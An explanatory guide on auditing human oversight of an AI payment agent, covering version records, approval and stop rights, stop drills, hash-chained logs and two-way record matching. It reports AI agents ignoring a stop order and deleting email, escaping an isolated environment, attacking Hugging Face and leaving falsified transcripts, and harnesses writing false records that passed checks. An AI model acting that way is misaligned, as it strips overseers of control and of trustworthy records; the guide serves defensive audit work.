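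A fixed identifier still requires the bank to trust the provider's claim that it refers to the same model. If the bank runs the model on its own computers, it can check this claim by comparing a hash of the model's files with an earlier one. It can't do this if the model runs on the provider's computers.

### How to rebuild the configuration of 14 March

The assessor can work from the payment outwards:

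1. She takes the identifiers that the software wrote into the payment's own record, such as the model version and a hash of the instructions.
2. From the deployment records, she finds out which release the bank had installed on the server that handled the payment.
3. She starts with the full settings from 1 January and applies every recorded change up to the minute of the approval, but none after it.
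4. She checks the notices from the software company and the model's provider for changes that the bank did not make itself.
5. She compares the result with the identifiers from the first step.

If the configuration she rebuilds from deployment records and change histories doesn't match the identifiers from the run, either someone made a change without recording it or one of the records is wrong. She should normally give more weight to the identifiers, because deployment records and change histories often show only what someone intended to install. Without the identifiers, she can still rebuild the configuration, but she has nothing to check it against. A proof drill on one payment will show early on whether the bank records these identifiers at all.

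### Knight Capital: one system, two versions

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program called SMARS that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, began sending millions of orders by mistake. SMARS was ordinary software with no AI. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

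SMARS ran on eight servers. In the days before 1 August, Knight installed new code on them in stages, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting in an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with that flag therefore ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had once stopped sending orders when it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted those shares and never retested Power Peg. As a result, the eighth server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than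 460 million dollars.

In one attempt to fix the problem while the system was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

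Two versions of SMARS were in use that morning. The release plan would have indicated that all eight servers had the new code, and only comparing the servers themselves could reveal the difference. An assessor who inspected one server at random would have had a seven in eight chance of finding nothing wrong. She should therefore ask the bank for a hash of the software on every server and the identifier of the server that handled each payment.

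Knight's staff also controlled the system in the sense that they could change its software while it ran. But they changed it while mistaken about which code was causing the trouble. An organisation that claims its staff can intervene should be able to show that they can first find out what code is running.

### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces in full, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM PST. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompts, xAI said.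 The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

According to the statement, the fault was in the instructions, so a record of the model's version would have shown nothing unusual. The stated time of the change, "3:15 AM PST", is ambiguous because California was on daylight time in May. It could mean 10:15 or 11:15 UTC, and anyone sorting replies into before and after the change would have to ask which. xAI didn't name the person responsible or publish the exact change. Grok produced a reply that blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output about its own configuration is not a record of that configuration.

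A review process that one person can bypass gives weak assurance, and this was apparently not the first time. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change for another episode, in which Grok censored certain sources about Musk and Donald Trump.

Within two months of xAI publishing its prompts, Grok posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced them to an update, made at about 11 PM on 7 July, to code that fed into Grok. The company again blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. But the programmer Simon Willison noticed, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system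 prompt*, that a sentence from the prompt xAI blamed does not appear in the published history, which xAI updated by hand. An assessor who relied on that history would have concluded that Grok never received the sentence. She should ask for the instructions as the server sent them to the model, because a published or approved copy may be different.

### Why the original output has to be kept

Running the agent again may not reproduce its original proposal, even with the full configuration. A language model usually builds its answer by choosing each next piece of text at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same request can produce different answers. Small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can also change the result. One different step early on can change everything an agent does afterwards. The data may have changed too, since a rerun in September would use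 the current supplier register instead of the one from 14 March.

If the agent proposes a wrong account number in 10% of runs on a particular invoice, twenty reruns would all be correct about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Twenty correct reruns therefore wouldn't prove that the approver saw a correct proposal. Reruns can help estimate how often a configuration makes a mistake, but only the saved output can establish what it produced that day.

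Outputs can disappear quickly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of Grok's replies about South Africa within hours. The bank should therefore save each proposal when the agent makes it, somewhere neither the agent nor the payments team can delete it.

### Attaching session logs to software changes

Programmers have a similar problem with coding agents. A commit (a saved change to a program) shows which lines changed, but not which model wrote them, which tools it used or what it was told to do. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, want to attach that history to the commit:

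1. A collector outside the agent's reach records each session, including prompts, tool calls and replies.
2. When the commit exists, the collector computes a digest (a SHA-256 hash) of each session log.
3. It writes a statement that names the commit, the logs and their digests, the software that ran the agent, an accountable owner and, where known, the models, tools, policies and reviewers.
4. It signs the statement and stores it with the logs.
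5. Before the change goes into use, a separate program checks the signature and the digests, and blocks the change if the statement is missing or a log doesn't match.

The bank could use a payment or a customer complaint in place of the commit. It could then start with one payment and find the session that produced it.

Kainan and Hershman describe the design but don't report using it. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the logs are complete or true, and that any session the collector didn't capture will be missing. The format requires the version of the software that runs the agent but not the model's name, so a bank could follow it fully and still have no record of which model proposed a payment. In the worked example, the commit's owner is also its only reviewer, so the "reviewers" field doesn't establish that a second person reviewed the commit.

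### The gap in NIST's documentation draft

A bank may offer the model's official documentation as evidence of its version state. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a voluntary standard for such documents. The July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work because NIST considers documentation practices for systems less mature. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters (the numbers it learned in training), which excludes even the filters that commonly check a model's output.

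Zhao and colleagues point out that the template therefore has no defined field for approval gates and execution policies, which determine whether the software carries out an action. An organisation may add its own fields, but the draft doesn't specify what they should contain. Zhao proposed that NIST add a question to the template about what determines whether an action proposed by the model takes effect. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had also asked for more guidance on whole systems in response to an earlier text, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST invited comments on the July draft until 16 September 2026 and may still change it.

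The draft helps with one of the eight items, because it requires enough information to tell whether a given model is the one described. But a bank could meet every requirement without mentioning that a person approves payments. The draft also calls only for organisations to consider whether and how to keep older versions of their documents, so the description that applied in March may be gone by September.

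### When an update calls for fresh evidence

Power Peg worked until Knight changed the code around it, so a test from before 2005 would have given no evidence of how it behaved in 2012. Evidence that a human controls an AI system can go out of date in the same way, even if nobody has changed the approval step. Four kinds of change matter most.

| What changed | What the earlier evidence no longer establishes | Fresh evidence to request |
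|---|---|---|
| Approval rules, such as a higher threshold | Which payments wait for a person | The new rules, and test payments just above and below the threshold |
| The display | What the approver could see | Copies of the new screen |
| The system's typical errors | Whether approvers catch its mistakes | A new test with seeded cases that resemble the new errors |
| The system, but not the reviewers' training | Whether reviewers know what to look for | Updated training material, and the date each reviewer completed it |

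The typical errors are the easiest of these to overlook, because a new model can change them while every rule and screen stays the same. Suppose the old model sometimes added a zero to an amount, and approvers learned to spot it. The new model gets the amounts right but occasionally accepts a forged invoice. Even if it makes fewer mistakes overall, the approvers may catch a smaller share of them.

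After each update, the assessor should identify which propositions depend on the changed part and repeat only the tests for those. An assessor who repeated every test could never finish work on a system that changes weekly. For example, if the payment system refuses any payment without an approval number, a new model doesn't affect the evidence for that refusal, but it does affect the evidence that approvers notice bad proposals.

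Updates also divide her samples, as separate approvers do. Suppose she examined 59 payments from January to June and found no mistakes that an approver had missed, but the provider replaced the model on 1 April. If only 29 of the payments came after that date, they rule out only a miss rate of about 10% or more for the new model. She needs another 30 clean cases from the new model to rule out a rate of 5% or more. If the bank knows that the model changed but not when, she can't assign any payment to a version until the provider supplies the date.

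Returning to an earlier version also counts as an update. The bank may have tested that version thoroughly in January, but with different data, tools and settings. Knight's staff removed code they had installed only days before, but the servers did not go back to working as they had in July.

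## Records of the rights to approve, reject and stop

After establishing which system was running on 14 March, an assessor still has to find out whether the person who approved its 240,000-euro payment had the right to approve it and could have refused. The bank's policy may provide for both rights, but she can use them only if someone has assigned them to her, the software allows it, and she is at work when the payment arrives.

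### Five links from the policy to the click

The assessor can trace each right through five links and ask for a separate record of each.

| Link | Record to request | Dates and limits to check | Common break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy that creates the right | Every edition of the payment policy, and the decision that adopted it | When each edition applied, and to which payments | The policy mentions approval but gives nobody the right to reject or stop |
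| Its delegation to a named person | The signed delegation, or the entry in the register of rights | Start and end dates, the highest amount, and whether she may pass the right on | She changed jobs, or the delegation expired |
| The system permission that enables it | Her account's permissions on that day, and the log of changes to them | When IT switched each permission on or off, and the limit in the software | The software allows more than the delegation, or less |
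| The person's availability | Staff rosters, leave records, log-ins and workload | Her hours, her time zone, and cover at night and at weekends | The only person who can stop the agent is on holiday |
| Its use | The log of approvals, rejections and stop commands | The time of each one, and the account that gave it | Nobody has ever used the right, or a colleague used her account |

Suppose the approver's delegation allowed payments up to 250,000 euros but ended on 28 February, and IT never removed the permission. On 14 March the software still accepts her approval, and the approval log looks normal. The assessor finds the problem only by comparing the register with the account's permissions. Sometimes a person has the right but no access. If a new director received the right on 1 March but had no working account until 20 March, an approval in his name on 14 March needs an explanation.

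Checking the calendar can help establish whether an approver was available. 14 March 2026 was a Saturday, so the assessor should check the roster to see whether any approver was on duty. If none was, the approver may have logged in from home, but someone else may have used her password.

The assessor has to trace the right to stop the system separately from the rights to approve and reject, because different people often hold it. A payments officer may be able to reject any payment, while only the IT department or the software company can halt the agent.

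### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Training certificates and work history are evidence of competence and training. Authority depends on the policy, the delegation and the system permission. Support covers whatever else the person needs to do the job, such as enough time, a colleague who can explain the system's output, and a manager who accepts their rejections.

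The article doesn't specify how much of each is "necessary". The assessor can find a more exact model in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm. These firms must specify the skills their staff need and evaluate those skills regularly. Their risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. RTS 6 doesn't cover the bank's payment agent, but the assessor can ask the bank for its list of required skills and the latest evaluation of each approver.

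In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case about drivers who had lost access to their accounts after Uber suspected them of fraud. Uber said that its staff had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on its reviewers therefore needs evidence of what they did in each case, since a description of the review team may not be enough.

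### Approvals: a confirmation or a grant

In the earlier email example, someone confirmed an email in the agent's chat window, but the firm's policy required a grant from the authorization server. That server is separate from the agent and logs the grants it issues. The agent's own software logs the chat confirmation, so the only evidence that someone gave permission comes from the program that needed it.

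The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on rules for such grants. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft, builds on OAuth, a common standard that lets a program act for a person without knowing her password. For a sensitive payment, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The agent asks the authorization server for access to the payment system.
2. The server decides that this request needs a person's explicit consent, and contacts the approver by a separate route, such as a notification on her phone.
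3. She approves or refuses there.
4. If she approves, the server issues a token, which the agent presents to the payment system.

The agent may also ask for confirmation in its own window. Under the draft, this confirmation is not an authorization by itself, and the agent has to link it to a grant from the server. In September, an IETF working group replaced the July text, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), with its own draft, which keeps the point about confirmations that Zhao and colleagues quote.

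The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty, so a missing grant contradicts the bank's claim only if the claim or the bank's policy requires one. According to the July text, confirmation in the middle of a task may need more design work. Participants at a June working-group meeting debated whether such later approvals belong in the application itself, according to the minutes from IETF (2026).

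A grant is useful evidence only if it shows what the person approved. Under the July draft, an agent can typically use an access token for many transactions. It can exchange this for a transaction token, which works for only one transaction and fails if someone changes the amount. This protects well against tampering, but it doesn't prove that a person agreed to the amount, because the software may add the amount after the person has approved the wider access. The assessor should therefore ask for both the token and the request shown on the approver's phone.

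The draft's minimum audit fields have a similar weakness. They include the agent, the person it acts for, the action and the authorization decision, but Zhao and colleagues point out that they omit details such as the recipient. A bank could record every required field and still have no evidence of which account number the person approved. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the policy requires approval of such a detail and the independent records omit it, no reliable decision rule can return "supported".

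The assessor should also ask whether a person was involved in the grant. OAuth lets an agent obtain a token on its own behalf, and the log of such a token may look much like that of any other token. In the email example, the policy excluded these grants.

Three arrangements need further questions:

- **Batch approvals.** Zhao and colleagues defend these, because approving every action one at a time may encourage automation bias, and a grant for a defined batch is still checkable. The assessor needs the list of payments as it stood at the moment of approval, and evidence that nobody could add to it later.
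- **Standing permissions.** For each type of payment that the agent may make without asking again, the assessor needs the start date, the expiry date, the limit for each payment and the limit for the total. A permission for payments of up to 5,000 euros sounds modest, but fifty of them come to 250,000 euros.
- **Substitutes.** When the usual approver is away, the assessor needs the substitute's own delegation, its dates and a separate login. For payments that require two approvals, she should search for cases in which one person gave both, first as herself and then as the director's substitute.

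### Rejections: what happens next and what they cost

A right to reject has little effect if the payment goes out anyway. The assessor should pick several rejections and trace each one to its outcome to see whether the agent resubmitted the payment, split it into smaller ones, or sent it to an approver more likely to agree. There can be good reasons to release a payment after a rejection. RTS 6 has a sensible procedure for sending orders that a firm's automatic checks have blocked. The exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

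The assessor also has to find out what the software does if nobody answers. If it sends a payment after an hour without a reply, it is treating silence as consent, and the log should not record the payment as approved. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a log format that distinguishes a reviewer's deliberate decision to abstain from silence, a timeout or a fault. Their employer, Brightbeam AI, publishes the format as a draft, so few banks are likely to use it. But an assessor can ask any bank to record these outcomes separately, because a bank loses a useful warning if an approver marks a payment "I can't judge this" and the software records a timeout.

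She should then compare the effort of approving and rejecting by doing both on a test copy of the system. Approval may take one click, while rejection requires a reason from a menu, a written comment and a call to the department that ordered the goods. An approver with forty payments left at five o'clock may be tempted to approve them because it is quicker. The bank needs the reasons for rejections to correct the agent, but it could reduce the imbalance by asking for an equally short reason for approvals of large payments.

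Performance targets can penalise people for rejecting an AI system's output, even when the software makes rejection easy. The best-documented example concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, part of the US health insurer UnitedHealth. It predicts how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. According to a lawsuit described in ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023), it does this by comparing details such as the patient's age, diagnosis and home circumstances with 6 million patient records.

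The health news site STAT obtained internal documents about the program. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the program projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that the company had fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

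Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes the 1% as an overall target, so the target may have left a little room for individual exceptions. If a case manager has fifty patients with projected stays of 17 days each, the total is 850 days, and 1% of that is 8.5 days. A single patient who needs nine extra days would exceed that, unless other patients left early.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide on coverage. It told Healthcare Dive that those decisions follow the terms of the member's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance program. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted stays "are estimates only" (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*). But STAT's reporters Ross and Herman found records of a patient whose projected stay was 16.6 days. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director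 cited that estimate to argue that she no longer met Medicare's criteria.

One patient's file can't show how often this happened. The lawsuit adds little independent evidence, because the claims in the *Amended Complaint* (2024) are allegations and the complaint cites STAT's reporting. But the company's reply, even if accurate, doesn't fully answer the concern about the targets, because staff can risk their jobs by disagreeing with a program even when it is officially advisory.

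For the bank, the assessor should request the approvers' targets, bonus rules and appraisals, along with any complaints about slow or frequent rejections. The EDPS checklist includes protection from reprisal, which is hard to assess from a policy that promises it. Checking what happened to the people who rejected most is a better test. If the bank changed a target during the period, the assessor can also compare rejections before and after the change. If rejections fell sharply while the model stayed the same and the mix of payments stayed similar, that suggests approvers were responding to the target.

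### What a rejection rate can show

Suppose the agent produced 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers rejected 12. The reviewers caught at most 6% of the errors (12 / 200) and let at least 188 through, since some of the rejected outputs may have been fine.

The assessor can do this calculation only if she knows the number of errors, because the same 12 rejections could come from excellent or very poor reviewers.

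| Wrong outputs among 10,000 | Largest share that 12 rejections can have caught | Fewest errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 0 |
| 50 | 24% | 38 |
| 200 | 6% | 188 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 988 |

A high rejection rate is ambiguous too. If an AI system produced 200 wrong outputs and reviewers rejected 400 outputs in total, they may have caught every error or none of them. A bank that advertises a high rejection rate as proof of careful review should have to show how many of the rejections were correct.

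The assessor can estimate how many errors the reviewers missed by checking a random sample of the outputs they approved. Suppose she examines 299 of the 9,988 approved outputs and finds six errors. That is 2%, which suggests about 200 missed errors. Because six is a small number, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 75 to 430. If the reviewers missed 75 errors, their 12 rejections caught at most 14% of the total (12 / 87), and if they missed 430, less than 3%. She can safely conclude that the reviewers missed most of the errors.

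This method works only if she can recognise an error, perhaps using information that the bank received later. It also treats all errors alike. Twelve rejections that stopped the largest frauds would be worth more than a hundred that corrected spelling mistakes in the payment reference, so she should repeat the calculation by value as well as by number.

The total can also hide differences between people. If one of eight approvers made all 12 rejections, the others may have had easier payments, or they may have approved everything regardless of what they were sent. Comparing the kinds of payment each person handled will help show which.

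### Stopping: why a message to the agent is not enough

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. She had asked it to look through her email inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she ordered it to stop from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she posted screenshots of the exchange. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that it stopped only when she ended its processes there.

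The account comes from Yue. PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026) reproduces a TechCrunch report, which said that TechCrunch could not independently verify the incident. One such account doesn't show how often agents ignore their users, but it's clear how a stop command can fail. A command typed in a chat window is more text for the agent to process, and it works only if the agent acts on it. Ending the program from outside doesn't depend on what the agent does. Withdrawing the agent's access to the payment system doesn't either, as long as the payment system checks for the withdrawal. The IETF's July draft requires systems to stop using old permissions once they learn that someone has revoked them.

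An assessor should ask which of these mechanisms the bank's stop button uses. If the button only sends the agent a message, a successful test while the agent is behaving normally is weak evidence that the button will work when the agent is misbehaving.

### What the trading rules require of a kill function

Securities regulation has the most developed rules on stopping automated systems. Under RTS 6, a trading firm must have "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders as an emergency measure. To make this usable, the firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must always have direct access to the kill function or be in contact with someone who has access.

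*Kill functionality* (2017), from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, says that a firm with several trading systems may combine switches and procedures rather than rely on a single button. But one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all the orders at once, or any subset of them. A bank whose agent works through three payment channels can apply the same test by asking whether one decision halts all three or somebody has to call three departments.

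RTS 6 also requires a firm to have a policy on when to use the kill function and a plan for the orders and positions that remain afterwards. The firm must periodically test its procedure for reaching staff with enough authority outside trading hours. Every year it must test its shutdown arrangements and check that its controls can withstand twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The volume check makes sense because a firm is most likely to need to stop the system when it is sending far more orders than usual.

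National supervisors have not all enforced the rules on algorithmic trading in the same way. A February briefing by ESMA (2026) lists pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing as areas where their practice had diverged. A rule's existence is therefore no evidence that a particular firm's stop works. The rule also has limits, since cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo completed trades.

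### A stop drill

Few organisations stop a working system often enough to have useful records of doing so, so the assessor should ask for a drill. She should choose the time herself and tell as few people as possible. RTS 6 requires firms to run their stress tests without affecting live trading, but a test copy of the bank's agent may have different permissions and no real payment queue. A reasonable compromise is to use the live agent with small payments to an account the bank owns, at an hour when few other payments are going out.

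Suppose she runs the drill on a Sunday evening, and the bank has agreed that a stop must take effect within sixty seconds of the command.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 22:00:00 | The assessor tells the duty officer to stop the agent |
| 22:06:10 | The officer reaches the only colleague on call who has permission |
| 22:07:00 | The colleague gives the stop command |
| 22:07:04 | The agent proposes its last payment |
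| 22:07:35 | The payment system accepts the last payment from the queue |
| Monday 06:00:00 | A scheduling program sends three payments that the agent set up on Friday |

The agent and the queue stopped within 35 seconds of the command, which meets the agreed limit. That limit excludes the seven minutes the people took, which is seven times as long as the software was allowed. The three payments on Monday contradict proposition 7 because they left the bank long after the command. The stop had switched off the agent but not the program carrying out its earlier instructions. An agent may also have given instructions to outside companies, for example by ordering goods, and a switch at the bank can't cancel those instructions.

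The drill starts with the assessor's order, so it doesn't measure how long the bank would take to notice a problem. In a real incident, that may be the longest part. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from an isolated training environment and ran for two and a half hours. When a company gives a total like this, an investigator should ask how much of it passed before anyone noticed, how much while staff decided what to do, and how much after the stop command. Better alerts would shorten the first period, clearer authority the second, and faster software the third. For comparison, RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event.

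The last part of the drill is the restart. Under RTS 6, when an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The assessor should ask the bank who is allowed to restart the agent, and whether the person who wants the payments to go out can do it alone. She should leave the agent off for a while to see whether it restarts without anyone's decision, because many servers automatically relaunch a program that has ended unexpectedly. Once an authorised person restarts it, she should check the old queue, in case the agent sends the payments that the stop was meant to prevent.

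## Checking that the records are true and complete

An assessor tracing the payment of 14 March to an approval, a screen, a configuration and a delegation relies mostly on records that the bank or its software company wrote about its own work. Someone may have altered those records later, left events out, or written something false in the first place. A company that calls its logs "tamper-proof" is addressing only the risk of later alteration.

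### What a hash chain protects

A record has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written. It is complete if every event it should cover has an entry. A record can have integrity and still be missing events.

A hash chain is a common way to protect integrity. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, as in this log of three payments.

| Entry | Contents | Link to the previous entry |
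|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 euros to a printer, approved by A | None |
| 2 | 240,000 euros to a builder, approved by B | Hash of entry 1 |
| 3 | 1,500 euros to a caterer, approved by A | Hash of entry 2 |

If a clerk later changes 240,000 to 24,000, the hash of entry 2 will no longer match the one stored in entry 3. A digital signature also stops matching if anyone alters the signed text.

But whoever runs the log can change entry 2, recompute the later link and sign everything again. The new chain will pass every check unless an outside party kept a copy of the original final hash, called a checkpoint. A trusted timestamp on that hash can serve as a checkpoint.

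Even a checkpoint doesn't reveal a fourth payment that the software never logged, because the three existing entries still fit together. If B never approved the 240,000 euros but the software wrote "approved by B", a checkpoint doesn't reveal that either, because the chain preserves the false statement exactly as the software wrote it.

### Matching two records in both directions

To find missing and invented entries, the assessor needs a second record of the same events, kept by a party outside the audited system's control. A mail gateway can keep this record for emails, a separate authorization server for approvals, and a company's bank for its payments. If the bank is the audited party, the assessor can use the clearing system that passes its payments to other banks. Transfers between two accounts at the same bank never reach that system, so for those she may have to ask the account holders.

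Suppose the agent's log lists 12,397 payments and the clearing system lists 12,400. Comparing the totals suggests that three are missing from the log. Matching the entries one by one would show that more are missing if the log also contains payments that the clearing system doesn't list.

| Result of matching | Payments | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| In both records | 12,395 | The payment happened, but the payee, account and amount still have to agree |
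| Only in the clearing system | 5 | The log omitted them, or a person paid through the agent's account |
| Only in the agent's log | 2 | The payments failed, the clearing system dated them a day later, or the entries are false |

She has to match the log and the clearing system in both directions. Looking up each log entry in the clearing system tests whether the recorded payments occurred, and looking up each of the clearing system's payments in the log tests whether the log is complete. If five payments were missing from the log and five entries in it were false, the totals would still agree.

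Each independent system records only the events that pass through it. The clearing system's records can show that 240,000 euros left the bank, but not whether anyone approved the payment. To check that, the assessor needs a record of approvals that the agent's own software didn't write. Comparing the two records still won't reveal a payment made through a channel that neither covers.

### Why the bank's own records can't support "every payment"

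The bank's records look the same whether or not its software failed to log an unapproved payment. Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that no reliable decision rule that uses only the audited party's records, even signed ones, can return "supported" for a claim about every action.

The same argument applies to approvals. If the agent's software keeps the only record that a person approved a payment, its log could look the same whether or not she did.

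The proof rests on a simplified model with these assumptions:

- The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may leave actions out, but never records an action it didn't take.
- The independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge its records.
- An approval that the independent writer records for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.
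- A record described as complete contains every event of its kind in the period.

All of these can fail in real organisations. Software can record actions that never happened, colleagues share passwords, and the mail gateway may belong to an IT department that reports to the same director as the agent's team. If the audited party can also invent entries, a finding of "supported" is even harder to justify. A finding of "contradicted" is also less secure if it relies on the party's own log to show that the agent took the action. But a bank has little reason to invent a violation, so an entry that counts against the bank deserves more trust than one in its favour.

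A second writer is necessary for the verdict "supported" but may not be enough. The assessor also needs evidence that every payment must pass through the system whose record she is using. A bank could provide some of this evidence by letting her inspect the network rules and try to send a test payment that bypasses the system.

### An experiment with falsified agent records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well different checks expose false records. They studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents by passing messages between the model and its tools. The harness normally also writes the record of what the agent did.

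The study first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing similar, and the other three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgements, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16. The human reviewers checked other properties but not this one, so the result has had less human checking than its importance warrants.

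The researchers then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Careful reading didn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals. Three AI models and twenty people judged whether each copy had been altered.

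| Reader | Altered copies identified | Originals wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations only because it flagged so many records. Claude did best overall but still missed about half of the alterations. The researchers had screened them to make sure they were hard to spot. Clumsier ones would probably be easier to find, but someone who falsifies an approval log is likely to take some care.

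The successful method was two-way matching. A program outside the harness kept a ledger of every message to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. In the best test, the researchers fixed the matching rules before they ran the agents, and the checks detected 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed text flagged none of the 84 records that nobody had altered. The check for missing text flagged 15 of them, correctly each time, because a widely used harness had dropped some of the model's tool requests without recording them.

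In an earlier test, the checks caught 109 of 115 altered records but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. The researchers reduced that 37 to one only by adding exceptions to the rules while they could see those records. The test on 84 records is more convincing because they couldn't adjust the rules to fit it. But an AI model that knew the rules found one way past them, which a one-line change then blocked.

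It also matters where the second record is made. In one experiment, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed and recorded the same false result. The ledger's copy of the messages repeated the error, but the ledger of processes revealed it in all 11 runs where this happened, because it contained the test's actual outcome. Similarly, for a payment agent, a clearing record is better evidence than a second copy of the agent's messages.

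The experiments' conditions were quite different from a bank's. Five harnesses worked on 14 coding tasks, for at most seven minutes each. The researchers controlled the sandbox (an isolated test environment) and could log everything at two points, whereas a payment agent may run for months and work through other companies' systems. They also answered all confirmation prompts in advance, so the study doesn't measure how often records of *human* approvals are false. The study gives strong evidence that a valid hash chain is no reason to believe a record, and good evidence that matching records against an outside ledger works better than reading them, when the ledger covers the relevant events.

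### Six days at OpenAI

Even an independent investigator may have to work with whatever records the company provides. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

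| Condition | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Time | Two days on site, which OpenAI later extended to six |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events from 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Models | No access to the main model involved, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack |
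| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The extra days made a large difference. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196.

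They tested its completeness by taking 100 random messages between agents and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity, because many were incomplete. An assessor who gets an export from a bank could run the same test in an afternoon.

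The records had other weaknesses. Roughly 7% of the transcripts were false in places, though the falsifications the investigators found were small. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The investigators found errors in its analysis and thought its summaries may have been too charitable. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

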